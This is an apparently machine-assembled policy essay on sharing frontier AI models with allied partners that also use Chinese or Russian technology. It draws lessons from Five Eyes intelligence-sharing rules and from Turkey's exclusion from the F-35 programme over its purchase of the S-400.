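# Sharing frontier AI with allies that also use a rival's technology

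## The problem and the ways a partner's other suppliers can matter

In June 2026 SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, lost access to Mythos because the White House suspected it of ties to China. Mythos is an AI model that the American company Anthropic gives only to selected organisations. SK Telecom denied having any such ties, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*.

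Mythos is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models available at a given time, but the problem is much older than such models. A state that shares something valuable, such as secret reports or a fighter aircraft, has to decide how much to share with partners whose other suppliers it does not trust. Partners buy from whomever they like, and some of those sellers belong to a state that the supplier treats as an adversary. Equipment, models and services from such a state are rival technology. In most recent disputes, the supplier has been the United States and the rival has been China or Russia. The partner can be an allied government or a private firm in an allied country. The supplier can also be a private firm, though usually one that acts under its government's rules.

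### What a partner can receive

A technology stack is the set of layers a digital system needs: chips, data centres and networks, cloud services (computing that customers rent over the internet), models, and the applications people use. Executive Order 14320, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), adds data pipelines and security measures to this list. Under the order, the Commerce Department promotes packages that contain every layer. One stated aim is to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries".

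Partners often combine layers from different suppliers instead. New Lines Institute's *Tech Stack Diplomacy* describes K2 Think, a model from a state-backed university in Abu Dhabi. Its developers started from Qwen 2.5, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba, and credited another Chinese developer, DeepSeek, for the method they used to fine-tune it. They trained and tested it on hardware from Cerebras, an American chipmaker, and it runs in data centres that the Emirati firm G42 operates. Whether K2 Think counts as rival technology depends on which layer one looks at, and so does the harm it could do to American technology used alongside it.

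The form in which the supplier shares AI also matters a great deal. Once a partner has bought and installed chips, the seller can't easily take them back, and the partner can train its own models on them or rent them out to third parties. The seller's influence then lies mostly in the conditions it set before the sale and its power to withhold the next shipment.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has a copy can run the model without the developer. According to a commentary from TRT World, the Turkish broadcaster, they can also strip out the safety layers, retrain the model, transfer its abilities into smaller ones, or build it into military and surveillance systems. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, but the leading American companies mostly keep the weights of their best models private.

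With hosted access, the model stays on its provider's servers. The partner sends questions or tasks over a network and gets answers back, and the provider can watch the traffic, change the model or end the service. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) compares this with arms sales. A fighter aircraft is largely fixed once the buyer has it, whereas the provider of a hosted model can keep changing what it does and who may use it. This control makes hosted access look like the safe option to a supplier, but it creates risks for the partner. Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) borrows two ideas from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman: a state at the hub of a network can cut others off from it, and it can monitor what passes through. A partner that relies on a hosted American model could be cut off or monitored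 in these ways.

### Export controls and deemed exports

An export control is a government rule that forbids people to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, or requires them to get a licence first. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on commercial technology with military uses. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines exports to include shipping or transmitting an item out of the country. The definition also includes releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which is called a deemed export. If a Brazilian engineer on a work visa reads controlled designs in an office in Texas, the law treats the designs as having gone to Brazil.

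The rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States or to naturalised citizens, as BIS's *Deemed exports* explains, but it has a counterpart overseas. If an American company sends controlled technology to a firm in one country, and that firm wants to show it to an employee from another, the firm may need a licence for a "deemed re-export". A partner can therefore receive American technology lawfully and still break American law by showing it to one of its own employees without a required licence.

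Hosted access fits this scheme badly. A user abroad receives only a model's answers, not its weights or source code, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States had not generally treated foreign use of remote software as an export. Controls nonetheless expanded from chips to models. The United States tightened its limits on advanced chips for China in October 2022. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration extended licensing to the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to models already in service. Its order barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff, from two of the company's models, as AFP reported in *Anthropic cuts access to AI models over US 'national security' order* (2026). In November 2026 BIS (2026) issued a further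 rule on the remote use of advanced chips through data centres in third countries.

### Four risks

The simplest worry is that the rival observes the shared system. When Turkey bought the Russian S-400 air-defence system, American officials feared that its radars would help Russia learn how to detect the F-35, the American fighter that Turkey was also buying. A rival can learn this way without anyone's permission or any disloyalty by the partner, as long as its equipment operates near the shared system and the data that equipment records gets back to its maker.

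A rival may also obtain what the supplier shares, or the capability it provides. McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips. Diversion is the transfer of the chips themselves from an approved user to an unapproved one. The nearest equivalent for a hosted model is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs and gains some of its capability without access to its weights.

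The rival's component may also interfere with the shared system. An allied headquarters might reach a hosted American model over a telephone network whose Chinese-made equipment gets software updates from its manufacturer, and one bad update in a crisis would cut the connection. A clean record is only weak evidence of safety, because a rival with this power has good reason to save it for a crisis.

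Lastly, the rival may gain political leverage over the partner. China's licensing regime for rare earths, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers both need, gave its government a say over which companies and countries could have them, until China suspended the regime after talks with the United States in late 2025. New Lines Institute cites the regime as the Chinese counterpart of American chip controls. Such leverage can influence ministers even if the rival's technology has no flaws. A partner that depends on the rival for its telephone network or minerals may hesitate to join in sanctions, or may think it prudent to share something with the rival.

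How much each of these matters depends on what the supplier has shared. If it has shared model weights, a single theft is enough to lose control of them permanently. If it has shared chips, the likely problem is more gradual, with computing time going to customers the supplier would have refused. With hosted access, the weights stay with the supplier, so rival equipment in the partner's network gives no direct route to them. The remaining risks are that someone with a valid login misuses the service and that the partner reveals sensitive information in its own questions. The second risk can be serious, because a company that uses a model to search its software for flaws is also producing a list of ways to attack its systems.

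### Equipment, people, ownership and law

Debates about rival technology often confuse two kinds of risk that need different remedies. Some risks come from equipment and depend on where a device sits, what it can sense and who can update it. Engineers can inspect, move, isolate or replace such a device. Other risks come from people, owners and legal systems, and these remain even after all the rival's equipment has been removed.

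SK Telecom's case is of the latter sort. Tom's Hardware traces the American concern to the operator's parent, SK Group, whose affiliates have large interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* also points to the group's business in China. Neither attributes the concern to Chinese equipment in the operator's network. American chip rules now use ownership as a separate test. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The result of this test doesn't depend on whether the data centre uses only American hardware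 or has Huawei switches.

For individuals, the deemed-export rules depend mainly on citizenship and residence. If a person's status is uncertain, for instance because of a link to a missile programme, BIS looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties. BIS is then judging loyalty and exposure to pressure, which a technical inspection cannot determine.

A country's laws can affect a system through any company that has to obey them. Chinese law requires Chinese organisations to support the state's intelligence work, which is one reason even a well-made Chinese product can worry a supplier. American law can also affect a system this way. Woodward and Rogoyski note that when the June 2026 order took effect, businesses using the affected models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same moment, because Anthropic had to comply and neither the platforms nor their customers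 could do anything about it.

The distinction matters most for open-weight models from China. In July 2026 the Little Tech Association, an American lobby for start-ups, wrote to the US government that models which a company in an adversary's territory controls or operates remotely may deserve stricter rules in government and critical systems. It argued that publicly available weights should not face stricter rules when an American firm runs them on its own servers, unless some foreign control or exposure of data continues. Woodward and Rogoyski also distinguish a foreign-run service from a copy under national control. The distinction is sound for ownership and law, but whether the weights themselves contain something unwelcome is a question about the component and needs testing.

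### The partner's reasons

A partner usually has good reasons for using a rival's technology, and the simplest is price. ORF Middle East, a research institute, judges that Chinese open-weight models are now good enough for most business work at a fraction of what American companies charge. New Lines Institute reports that Airbnb's chief executive has said the company's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen because it is fast and cheap. It is hard to see why a supplier should treat the same business decision as carelessness or disloyalty when a company in Abu Dhabi makes it.

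Often the partner has already installed the rival's equipment. The United Arab Emirates has an extensive 5G network from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and China is its largest trading partner. Removing a working network takes money and time, which the partner must spend to avoid a danger that the AI supplier may describe only in outline, because the evidence is often secret.

The reason for keeping other suppliers that gained most force in 2026 was insurance against losing access. In June, businesses that had built Anthropic's models into their daily work were cut off in the middle of tasks, and the order restricting access at first contained no exception for allies. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. The restrictions were lifted within weeks, but the Commerce Department kept the power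 to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Ito (2026), in *AI sovereignty is about options, not ownership*, took the order as confirmation that access to AI systems had become a strategic concern. On this view, a country needs several suppliers more than it needs a national champion. Lawfare adds that tariff disputes and doubts about American commitments make partners less willing to accept dependence they might tolerate in calmer years.

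Close allies have behaved this way before. The United States kept the ability to deny access to GPS, its satellite navigation service, in a crisis, and Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that assurances from the controlling state are never fully credible, even between allies.

The United States and China control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, so a partner that hedges against one of them will mostly be relying on the other. Chicago Policy Review argues that Europe, by turning to China, would replace its present dependence with a deeper one. That seems right for hosted Chinese services and for networks that need constant maintenance. It is less convincing for open weights, because a model that a government has already copied to its own machines will keep running whatever the Chinese authorities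 decide. They can still withhold the next version, and the current one may be weaker in important ways. When British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, in July 2026, it did not achieve the most serious kind of software break-in on any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so on about twenty on average. An open-weight model may still be enough for a partner that wants protection against sudden loss more than it wants the best tool.

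### The supplier's choices

Broadly, a supplier has five options. It can share freely and accept the risk, as American companies do with most of their commercial AI services. It can share with segregation, keeping the shared system physically or logically apart from rival technology, which helps a good deal against a radar or router that collects data but very little against a compromised owner. It can share a weaker version, so that less is lost if something goes wrong. Chicago Policy Review expects this to become normal for frontier models, with different partners receiving different levels of capability, and United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI* makes an ally's case for priority or tiered access. It can require the partner to remove equipment or end a business tie. G42, for example, gave up its Chinese holdings after years of American pressure,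 and the Emirates got their AI partnership with the United States. Or it can refuse access, which a provider of hosted access can do at any time, even after granting it. Refusal protects the technology best in the short run, but it also gives the partner, and every other partner watching, another reason to keep a Chinese supplier.

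## Intelligence sharing since 1946: rules for passing on secrets

Intelligence agencies faced these choices decades before frontier models existed, and some of the rules they wrote are now public. The most important of these rules date from just after the Second World War. Britain and the United States had broken enemy codes together during the war, and in March 1946 they secretly agreed to continue in peacetime. Their agreement, later called UKUSA, covers signals intelligence, which agencies get by intercepting radio traffic, telephone calls and other transmissions. The National Security Agency (NSA) now does this work for the United States, and the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) does it for Britain. According to NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010), the agreement remains the foundation of their cooperation.

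Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined as junior members, and the group became the "Five Eyes". *Signals Intelligence in New Zealand during the Cold War* (Filer, 2019) dates the recognition of all three to July 1948 at the latest, but the NSA gives 1956 for Australia and New Zealand.

Buyers of controlled chips have to wait for permission, but under the 1946 UKUSA agreement Britain and the United States each promised to hand over signals intelligence "without request and as a matter of routine". Newsday quoted that phrase when the two governments published the text. NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955), a declassified file that includes a revision drafted in October 1956, contains the exceptions. Either side could leave a piece of work out of the exchange of results only if the other agreed. It could withhold a method or technique, such as a way of breaking a code, without the other's consent,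 but it had to tell the other and describe the missing item well enough to convey its significance.

Both sides could tolerate this openness because each kept a say over where its information went next. Under originator control, whoever supplied information decides who else may receive it. The third-party rule applies that idea to other countries. A rare text of the rule is in the 1961 General Security Agreement between Britain and the United States, which the campaign group Privacy International obtained through a lawsuit and described in *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018). The receiving government promised not to release the information to a third government without approval, to protect it about as well as its owner did, and to use it only for the purpose given. It also promised to respect any patents or trade secrets involved.

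### From an intercept to an ally's desk

Suppose an American station in the late 1950s picks up a foreign army's coded message, and a report based on it reaches an official in London. Declassified rules from 1946 to 1961 are enough to trace how it got there. The current rules are still secret and no doubt differ in detail.

The NSA sends the intercepted message to GCHQ without waiting for a request, and it doesn't have to explain how it got the message. The agency that decodes and analyses the message then assigns the result to a category. Under 1953 rules that the NSA has released, the top category was for material whose source or content needed protection above all else, and it included most results of codebreaking. The rules for the lowest category were much looser. If a commander needed the material urgently and had no secure channel, staff could even send some of it uncoded, in wording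 that hid its source.

The report also carries a label. NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Security and Dissemination Regulations* (1946) required every sheet of decoded material to bear the words TOP SECRET and the code word CREAM. *ICD 710*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, governs modern American markings, which are more explicit about sharing. A document marked "REL TO USA, GBR" may go to Britain, but sending it to any other country takes a new decision. One marked "NOFORN" may not go to foreigners, and "ORCON" (originator controlled) limits how far even other American agencies can pass a document on.

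The report travels to London by approved courier in a sealed bag, or in a cipher reserved for this kind of traffic. The agencies have exclusive telecommunications links, and outside lines need specific approval from the national signals intelligence board. Security officials now call such approval accreditation, which means that an authority has checked a network and accepted it for material up to a certain level of secrecy. This matters for a partner that uses a rival's technology, because the approval applies to the channel. Washington did not have to approve a nearby telephone exchange as long as the report never went through it. American politicians have since threatened to cut sharing with allies, including Spain, over Huawei equipment.

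The official who reads the report in London has to be "indoctrinated", meaning they have passed special security enquiries and learned where such material comes from. Each government keeps a complete list of its indoctrinated staff and tells the other roughly how many there are in each department. These readers also face limits on how they can act on a report. In wartime, commanders were, where practicable, to send out a reconnaissance flight or arrange some other deception before attacking a target, so that the enemy would have another explanation for the attack. In peacetime, protecting the source came first. The rules also barred both sides from passing the material to anyone who might use it for commercial gain.

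If the official wants to show the report to a Dutch colleague, London has to ask Washington first, even if the report has been rewritten to include British material. Under a 1950 understanding on classified information, published in the State Department's records, each government needed the other's consent to disclose even information of joint origin. It could freely disclose only information that was wholly its own. The UKUSA appendices also required consent for sharing with the agreement's junior members. GCHQ could not give American items to Australia without American consent, unless Britain and the United States had agreed otherwise.

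Liaison officers informally helped check that partners kept these rules. Each side posted a senior officer to the other's country, and these officers normally had unrestricted access to the parts of the host agency that produced signals intelligence, except those holding material it did not exchange. Someone with that access every day learns a good deal about how the hosts keep secrets. There were also formal checks. In 1976 New Zealand invited the heads of communications security from GCHQ and its Australian counterpart to report on New Zealand's practices. By Filer's account, their findings were a powerful additional reason to create a single national agency, and the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB) opened the next year.

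### Partners outside the inner group

Countries outside the five got much less. Britain and the United States each needed the other's agreement to deal with an outsider on signals intelligence, and each had to share what it gained. In the 1950s American officials planned a new agreement with a country whose name the NSA has blacked out. They wanted assurances that its intelligence service, and everyone else there who used the material, would meet minimum standards that the United States already followed. Under another arrangement of the period, according to NSA papers, technical help had fixed limits and foreign units got new equipment only on loan, so the lender could ask for it back, which a seller of chips usually can't do.

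*On Foreign Disclosure of U.S. Intelligence* (Federation of American Scientists, 2015) quotes the current American directive, ODNI's *ICD 403*, under which agencies share intelligence with foreign governments when the law allows it and it is clearly in the national interest. The sharing should have a specific purpose and usually a limited duration. The directive defines disclosure as showing or telling a foreign recipient something without handing over a copy, and release as letting the recipient keep one. A cautious agency can therefore let a visiting minister read a paper without keeping it. Giving an ally hosted access to an AI model instead of a copy of its weights is similar, but the comparison is imperfect because the minister may remember what the paper said.

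In 1961, an annex to the General Security Agreement excluded private contractors under the ownership, control or influence of a third country from classified contracts, unless the government that owned the information made an exception. American chip rules now apply a similar test.

### New Zealand, 1985

In 1985 the United States cut some of its intelligence ties with New Zealand, one of the five, in a dispute over nuclear ships. David Lange's Labour government had barred nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships from New Zealand's waters. In late 1984 the United States tested its resolve by proposing a visit from the USS Buchanan, an old destroyer that probably carried no nuclear weapons. Lange wanted more certainty. According to NZHistory, the New Zealand government's history website, his government refused the visit on 4 February 1985, and within days Washington cut its "visible" intelligence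 and military ties. It also withdrew its guarantee to defend New Zealand. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Responds Sharply to New Zealand* (1985) quoted the American defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, calling the refusal "a serious attack" on ANZUS, the alliance of Australia, New Zealand and the United States.

Less visible ties partly survived. Filer, drawing on GCSB papers and a draft history by the agency's first director, writes that powerful people in Washington wanted to end intelligence relations completely. Lieutenant General Faurer, the director of the NSA, and other officials argued against damaging the five-country arrangement. The United States settled on a large cut instead. According to sources of another historian, Alexandra Neems, the NSA asked the other members to remove American content from whatever they gave New Zealand, and the GCSB lost its place at an allied conference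 on signals intelligence in the Far East.

The GCSB went on collecting for its allies. In 1985 and 1986 its station at Tangimoana intercepted 165,174 messages from Soviet, French, Vietnamese, Argentine and many other targets. Some of these countries were of little direct interest to New Zealand. After French agents bombed the Greenpeace ship Rainbow Warrior in Auckland harbour in July 1985, New Zealand still felt able to ask the NSA and GCHQ to monitor certain telephones in Paris.

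Originator control made this halfway position possible. The Americans could withdraw their own items from a shared stream without breaking up the group, because everyone already accepted that the items remained theirs. But the NSA could not do all the filtering itself, so Britain, Australia and Canada had to remove American material from their own reports before sending them to Wellington, and Washington had to trust them to do it thoroughly.

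The cut did not make New Zealand drop its ban, which it wrote into law in 1987. The government also gave the GCSB more money and staff, and in 1987 it approved a station at Waihopai to intercept satellite communications, partly so that the country would depend less on others. The station opened in 1989. It was an early example of the hedging that AI suppliers now encourage when they cut off a partner, although New Zealand's new capability also ended up serving the alliance.

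Repairing the relationship took decades. AFP's *US Signals Thaw In 20-Year Military Standoff With New Zealand* (2005) reported that the United States had let New Zealand join an exercise off Singapore to practise intercepting ships carrying weapons of mass destruction, but would not say whether this meant a wider thaw. It described intelligence cooperation as still withheld, with exceptions. Filer writes that contact among all five agencies grew rapidly from the start of the century, which suggests that the agencies repaired their ties more quickly than the two governments admitted. In 2010 the two governments signed the Wellington Declaration on a renewed partnership, and in 2016 an American warship, the USS Sampson, visited New Zealand while the ban that had kept the Buchanan out was still in force.

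### The interruptions of 2025

Ukraine had far fewer options than New Zealand when the United States stopped sharing intelligence with it. Okrainec's *U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Ukraine Suspension and Restoration* (2025) dates the start of the pause to 3 March 2025. Two days later, CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed that President Trump had asked for it. Ratcliffe explained that the order followed a dispute with President Zelenskyy over peace talks with Russia (The Record, *Trump orders halt to intelligence sharing with Ukraine, CIA director says*). A Ukrainian official said the pause applied to all intelligence, not just material for strikes inside Russia (Semafor, *CIA director says US has paused intelligence-sharing with Ukraine*, 2025). On 11 March, after Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a month-long ceasefire, the United States agreed to resume sharing (Michigan Public,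 2025).

No one had accused Ukraine of leaking or of using Russian equipment. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, the common view was that the pause was meant to push Ukraine towards negotiations. The pause began and ended within nine days, and it very likely played some part in Ukraine's decision. Such pressure probably works best on a partner that is fighting a war and can't replace the lost intelligence in time. New Zealand could wait because it faced no such emergency.

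Later that year some of the services that supply intelligence to the United States began to share less. DutchNews' *Security services still sharing data with US despite concerns* (2025) reported that in April the two Dutch services, the civilian AIVD and the military MIVD, had not reduced their cooperation, although former officials worried about what might happen to data on Dutch citizens. One source said cooperation was essential in some matters. By October the heads of both services said publicly that they were sharing less. DutchNews' *Dutch intelligence services now share less information with US* (2025) linked their caution to what they saw as an increasingly autocratic course under President Trump. The head of the AIVD spoke of being alert to the politicisation of Dutch intelligence and to human rights violations.

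In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean after American forces began destroying such boats with missiles. Britain considered the strikes illegal and did not want to be complicit, according to *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns* (Bertrand, 2025). The report relied on unnamed sources, but Daily Sabah's *UK halts sharing some intel with US over deadly Caribbean strikes* noted that the prime minister's office did not deny it. Canada would continue to work with the US Coast Guard but did not want its intelligence used to target boats, according to Just Security's *Early Edition* (2025). Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, ordered his security forces to suspend all communication with American security agencies for as long as the strikes continued.

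These governments were enforcing the old rule that the recipient may use information only for the purpose for which it was shared. They could not go to court or retrieve what they had already sent, so they withheld further reports. They also had a legal reason to do so. Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support*, written when the strikes had killed 83 people, argues that states have a duty to stop helping.

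The effect depended on how easily the United States could find the information elsewhere. American officials said that losing the British material would not seriously hurt their operations. Colombia, however, had supplied 85 per cent of the actionable intelligence that the main American anti-smuggling task force had used since January 2024, according to figures from a Democratic congressman in The Week's *UK, Colombia halt intel to US over boat attacks*. Two other Democrats, Himes and Castro (2025), wrote to the director of national intelligence to ask whether the reports were accurate. They warned that losing partners' trust would weaken an advantage that neither China nor Russia could match.

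The Dutch maintained relations with the United States, and in 2026 the head of the MIVD, Peter Reesink, told journalists that ties were still strong. He also said that Europe had to stand on its own feet, Deutsch reported for Reuters. Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's MI6, had been travelling widely to find partners who could reduce its dependence on American data, according to Intelligence Online's *Blaise Metreweli, prospectrice éperdue d'alliances de renseignement face à l'instabilité américaine* (2026). Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) found the same trend towards autonomy among American allies generally. Intelligence services seem to have drawn the lesson that French and other officials drew from the cut-off of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

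### What the rules leave to trust

This system is very useful to a supplier that only half trusts its partners, because it allows many levels of sharing between everything and nothing. An agency can remove one country's items from a report, let someone read a document without keeping a copy, lend a machine, or stop sharing on a single subject. It can change these decisions later without renegotiating anything, and either side can leave UKUSA at any time by giving notice. Being able to pull back makes it easier to share in the first place.

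Stopping the flow of intelligence, however, does not affect reports that have already arrived. Canadian authorities produced inaccurate intelligence on Maher Arar, which the American government later received. American officials detained him for 12 days and sent him to Syria, where he was tortured. Rules on how intelligence may be used or passed on can give the supplier grounds for complaint after such a case, but they can't undo the harm.

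Leaks are also hard to trace. Dozens of people in several countries may have read the same report, and the supplier will often see only the result, such as an enemy unit suddenly changing its codes, which it may have done for other reasons. A recipient suspected of passing on a fact can say, perhaps truthfully, that it learned the fact from another source. Investigators can use the lists of indoctrinated staff to decide whom to question, but the lists don't show who talked. A company that provides hosted access to an AI model is better placed to trace leaks because it can log every request, although its logs won't record what a customer does with the answers.

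Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether agencies comply. Governments have treated their own oversight bodies as third parties under the third-party rule, so a parliamentary committee may need a foreign agency's consent to see what that agency supplied. Privacy International thinks agencies are unlikely to consent and suggests adding an exception that would let both countries' oversight bodies review shared information.

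## Turkey, the S-400 and the F-35, 2017 to 2026

In July 2019 Turkey, a NATO member since 1952, began to receive the Russian S-400 air-defence system. It was also buying the F-35 and had already sent pilots to Arizona to train on it. An intelligence agency can remove one country's items from a report and share the rest, but a fighter aircraft cannot be divided that way, so the United States had to choose whether to supply the F-35 at all.

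The F-35 is an American stealth fighter whose shape and coatings reflect very little of a radar's signal back to it. The United States develops it with a group of partner countries that once included Turkey, which planned to buy about a hundred and made parts for every partner's aircraft. The S-400 is a Russian system of radars, command vehicles and missile launchers for shooting down aircraft. Washington expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme within days of the country's first S-400 delivery, and seven years later the two governments were still negotiating over the Russian missiles.

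### What the radar could learn

A radar sends out pulses and records the echoes. A stealth aircraft such as the F-35 still returns an echo, but it is usually so faint that the radar's software discards it along with echoes from birds and weather. The echo's strength depends on the radar's frequency and its angle to the aircraft. Low frequencies generally detect stealthy shapes better but locate them less precisely. Tracking the F-35 reliably requires knowing its signature, which is what its echo looks like from many angles and at several frequencies.

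Collecting an aircraft's radar signature from a distance is hard because the radar crew sees only a few weak echoes and can't be sure which of them, if any, came from the aircraft. A Turkish crew would serve in the same armed forces as the F-35 pilots, so it could identify the right echoes by comparing its recordings with the aircraft's position at each second of a flight. After several hundred flights, the signature would be fairly complete. If the recordings reached Russia, engineers there could adjust the radar's software to keep faint echoes that match the signature, and every Russian S-400 could receive the update.

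The physics in this account is standard. American officials also claimed that Russia would get the data and that the data would make a real difference, and the public has mostly had to take their word for both. In July 2019 the White House called the S-400 a "Russian intelligence collection platform" that could not coexist with the F-35, but it published no measurements. ABC News' *Trump says Turkey has agreed to remove Russian defense systems* (2026) still described the danger as something American officials feared might happen.

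Some known facts make the risk of the S-400 collecting radar data on the F-35 look smaller. On routine peacetime flights, F-35s usually carry small reflectors that enlarge their radar echo, so that air-traffic controllers can see them and foreign radars don't record their true echo. Russia had also stationed S-400s in Syria since 2015, close to airspace where Israel flew F-35s, so it already had chances to collect echoes. And Turkey meant to base its F-35s at Malatya, about 500 kilometres from the airfield near Ankara where the first S-400 parts landed. But a hundred aircraft fly a great deal over thirty years, pilots sometimes need to train without the reflectors, and missile batteries can move. The Syrian radars also couldn't easily match their echoes to known flights. The objection to Turkey operating both systems seems sound to me in principle, but nobody outside the governments concerned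 can tell how large the loss would have been.

A network link would have made things worse. To avoid being shot down by their own side, NATO aircraft carry equipment that answers a coded radio challenge, and NATO forces share aircraft positions over encrypted data links. If Turkey had connected the S-400 to these systems, Russian-made computers would have held allied codes and a live, labelled picture of the F-35s in range, with no need to match recordings afterwards. Turkey has promised not to integrate the S-400 into NATO (Daily Sabah, *Türkiye says S-400 stance unchanged amid talks with US on F-35s*, 2025), but a battery that works alone has more trouble telling friend from foe.

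The F-35 also depends on support software, then called ALIS, which records faults, orders spare parts, helps to plan missions and sends data back to the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. "The S-400 is a computer. The F-35 is a computer," Katie Wheelbarger, a senior Pentagon official, said in 2019, adding that nobody should hook their computer to an adversary's. But an air force does not have to put a missile battery on the same network as a squadron's maintenance system, and careful segregation could keep them apart. The danger is that a partner's administrators get careless, or that someone with access to both systems carries data across.

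Russian staff might have learned a good deal without a network connection. Turkish crews trained in Russia, and an S-400 needs spare parts and software from its maker. A technician who replaces a failed disk or reads the error logs can leave with recorded data, and one who installs an update can add a function the owner doesn't know about. Turkish officials said their own personnel would control the system. There is no public evidence that any Russian took radar data out of Turkey, and Turkey never received an F-35, so there was little radar data on the aircraft to take.

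### From the Patriot talks to the sanctions

Before it turned to Russia, Turkey tried for years to buy long-range air defence elsewhere, and it depended on allies in the meantime. In 2013 the United States, Germany and the Netherlands sent batteries of Patriot, the American equivalent of the S-400, to southern Turkey because of the war in Syria. In 2015 the Americans and Germans announced that they would withdraw theirs. Turkey wanted its own Patriots, with a share of the production and some of the technology, but it could not agree on terms with the United States. It chose a Chinese system in 2013 but dropped the plan in 2015 after its allies objected.

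Turkey then turned to Russia. The 2017 contract covered four S-400 battalions for $2.5 billion, according to *Кремль* (2026), a report in the Russian government's newspaper, Rossiyskaya Gazeta, and Russia lent Turkey part of the money. In December 2018 the State Department told Congress of a possible Patriot sale worth $3.5 billion. By then Turkey had a delivery date from Moscow, and the American offer depended on its giving up the Russian deal. President Trump later blamed the Obama administration for refusing to sell Patriots earlier. That account is somewhat too favorable to Turkey, which had turned down American bids over price and technology. But Turkey had a real reason to want missiles that nobody could recall, because its allies had just withdrawn theirs.

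The first Russian transport aircraft landed near Ankara on 12 July 2019. Five days later the White House announced that it was removing Turkey from the F-35 programme, and Congress then wrote the exclusion into law. Section 1245 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2020 bars the transfer of F-35s to Turkey unless the secretaries of state and defence jointly certify that it has met several conditions. Brody (2026) lists them in *After Ankara*, written for JINSA, a Washington group that opposes selling Turkey the jet. Turkey must no longer possess the S-400 or its associated equipment and personnel, so a promise to leave the system switched off would not be enough. It must also give credible assurances that it won't accept the S-400 again, and it must not have bought or accepted any other Russian equipment since July 2019 that might compromise the F-35.

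The United States sanctioned Turkey under a separate law, the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act of 2017 (CAATSA). It requires the president to penalise anyone who knowingly makes a significant deal with Russia's arms industry. The law aims to reduce Russia's arms sales, so it applies whether or not the buyer owns American aircraft. Trump held off for 17 months after Russia delivered the S-400. During that time, Turkey tested the system's radars on Turkey's own American-made F-16s and, in October 2020, fired one of its missiles. Congress then passed a defence bill ordering Trump to act within 30 days, and the administration announced sanctions on 14 December 2020.

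The American sanctions applied to Turkey's defence procurement agency, the SSB, rather than to the country as a whole. The United States stopped issuing export licences to the agency, barred American loans or credits to it above $10 million, and froze the assets and restricted the visas of the agency's president and other senior officials. Brody writes that sanctioning the agency effectively stops Washington from selling Turkey major arms at all. But in January 2024, three days after Turkey's parliament approved Sweden's entry into NATO, the Biden administration notified Congress of a possible $23 billion sale of 40 new F-16s and upgrades for 79 older ones (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The sanctions hurt Turkish arms makers that needed American components more than they hurt Turkey's air force.

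### What removal cost

Erdoğan says Turkey invested $1.4 billion in the F-35 before its suspension from the programme. The Levant Files' *Turkey Ready to Relinquish S-400 Ownership in Bid to Rejoin F-35 Programme* (2026) cites a Congressional Research Service figure of about $1.7 billion in payments. The two figures may count different things. Six finished aircraft that belong to Turkey have stayed in the United States since 2019, and Turkey has received neither the aircraft nor a refund.

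Turkish industry lost future work as well. Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's head of procurement, estimated in July 2019 that Turkish companies would lose more than $9 billion over the life of the programme. She estimated that finding new manufacturers for more than 900 parts would cost the United States $500 million to $600 million. A 2020 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, counted about a thousand parts from Turkish suppliers, some of which no one else was making. Replacing those suppliers took much longer than excluding Turkey as a buyer. The Pentagon had first meant to stop using them by early 2020, but its contractors went on taking Turkish parts until 2022. For about three years, every new F-35 could therefore contain components from a country that Washington considered too risky to fly it. Buying the parts was less risky than letting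 Turkey fly the aircraft, because a factory that makes a piece of fuselage learns little about the aircraft's signature. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. State Department upholds Türkiye's exclusion from F-35 programme* reports that the removal disrupted supply chains and raised the programme's costs.

### Turkey's replies

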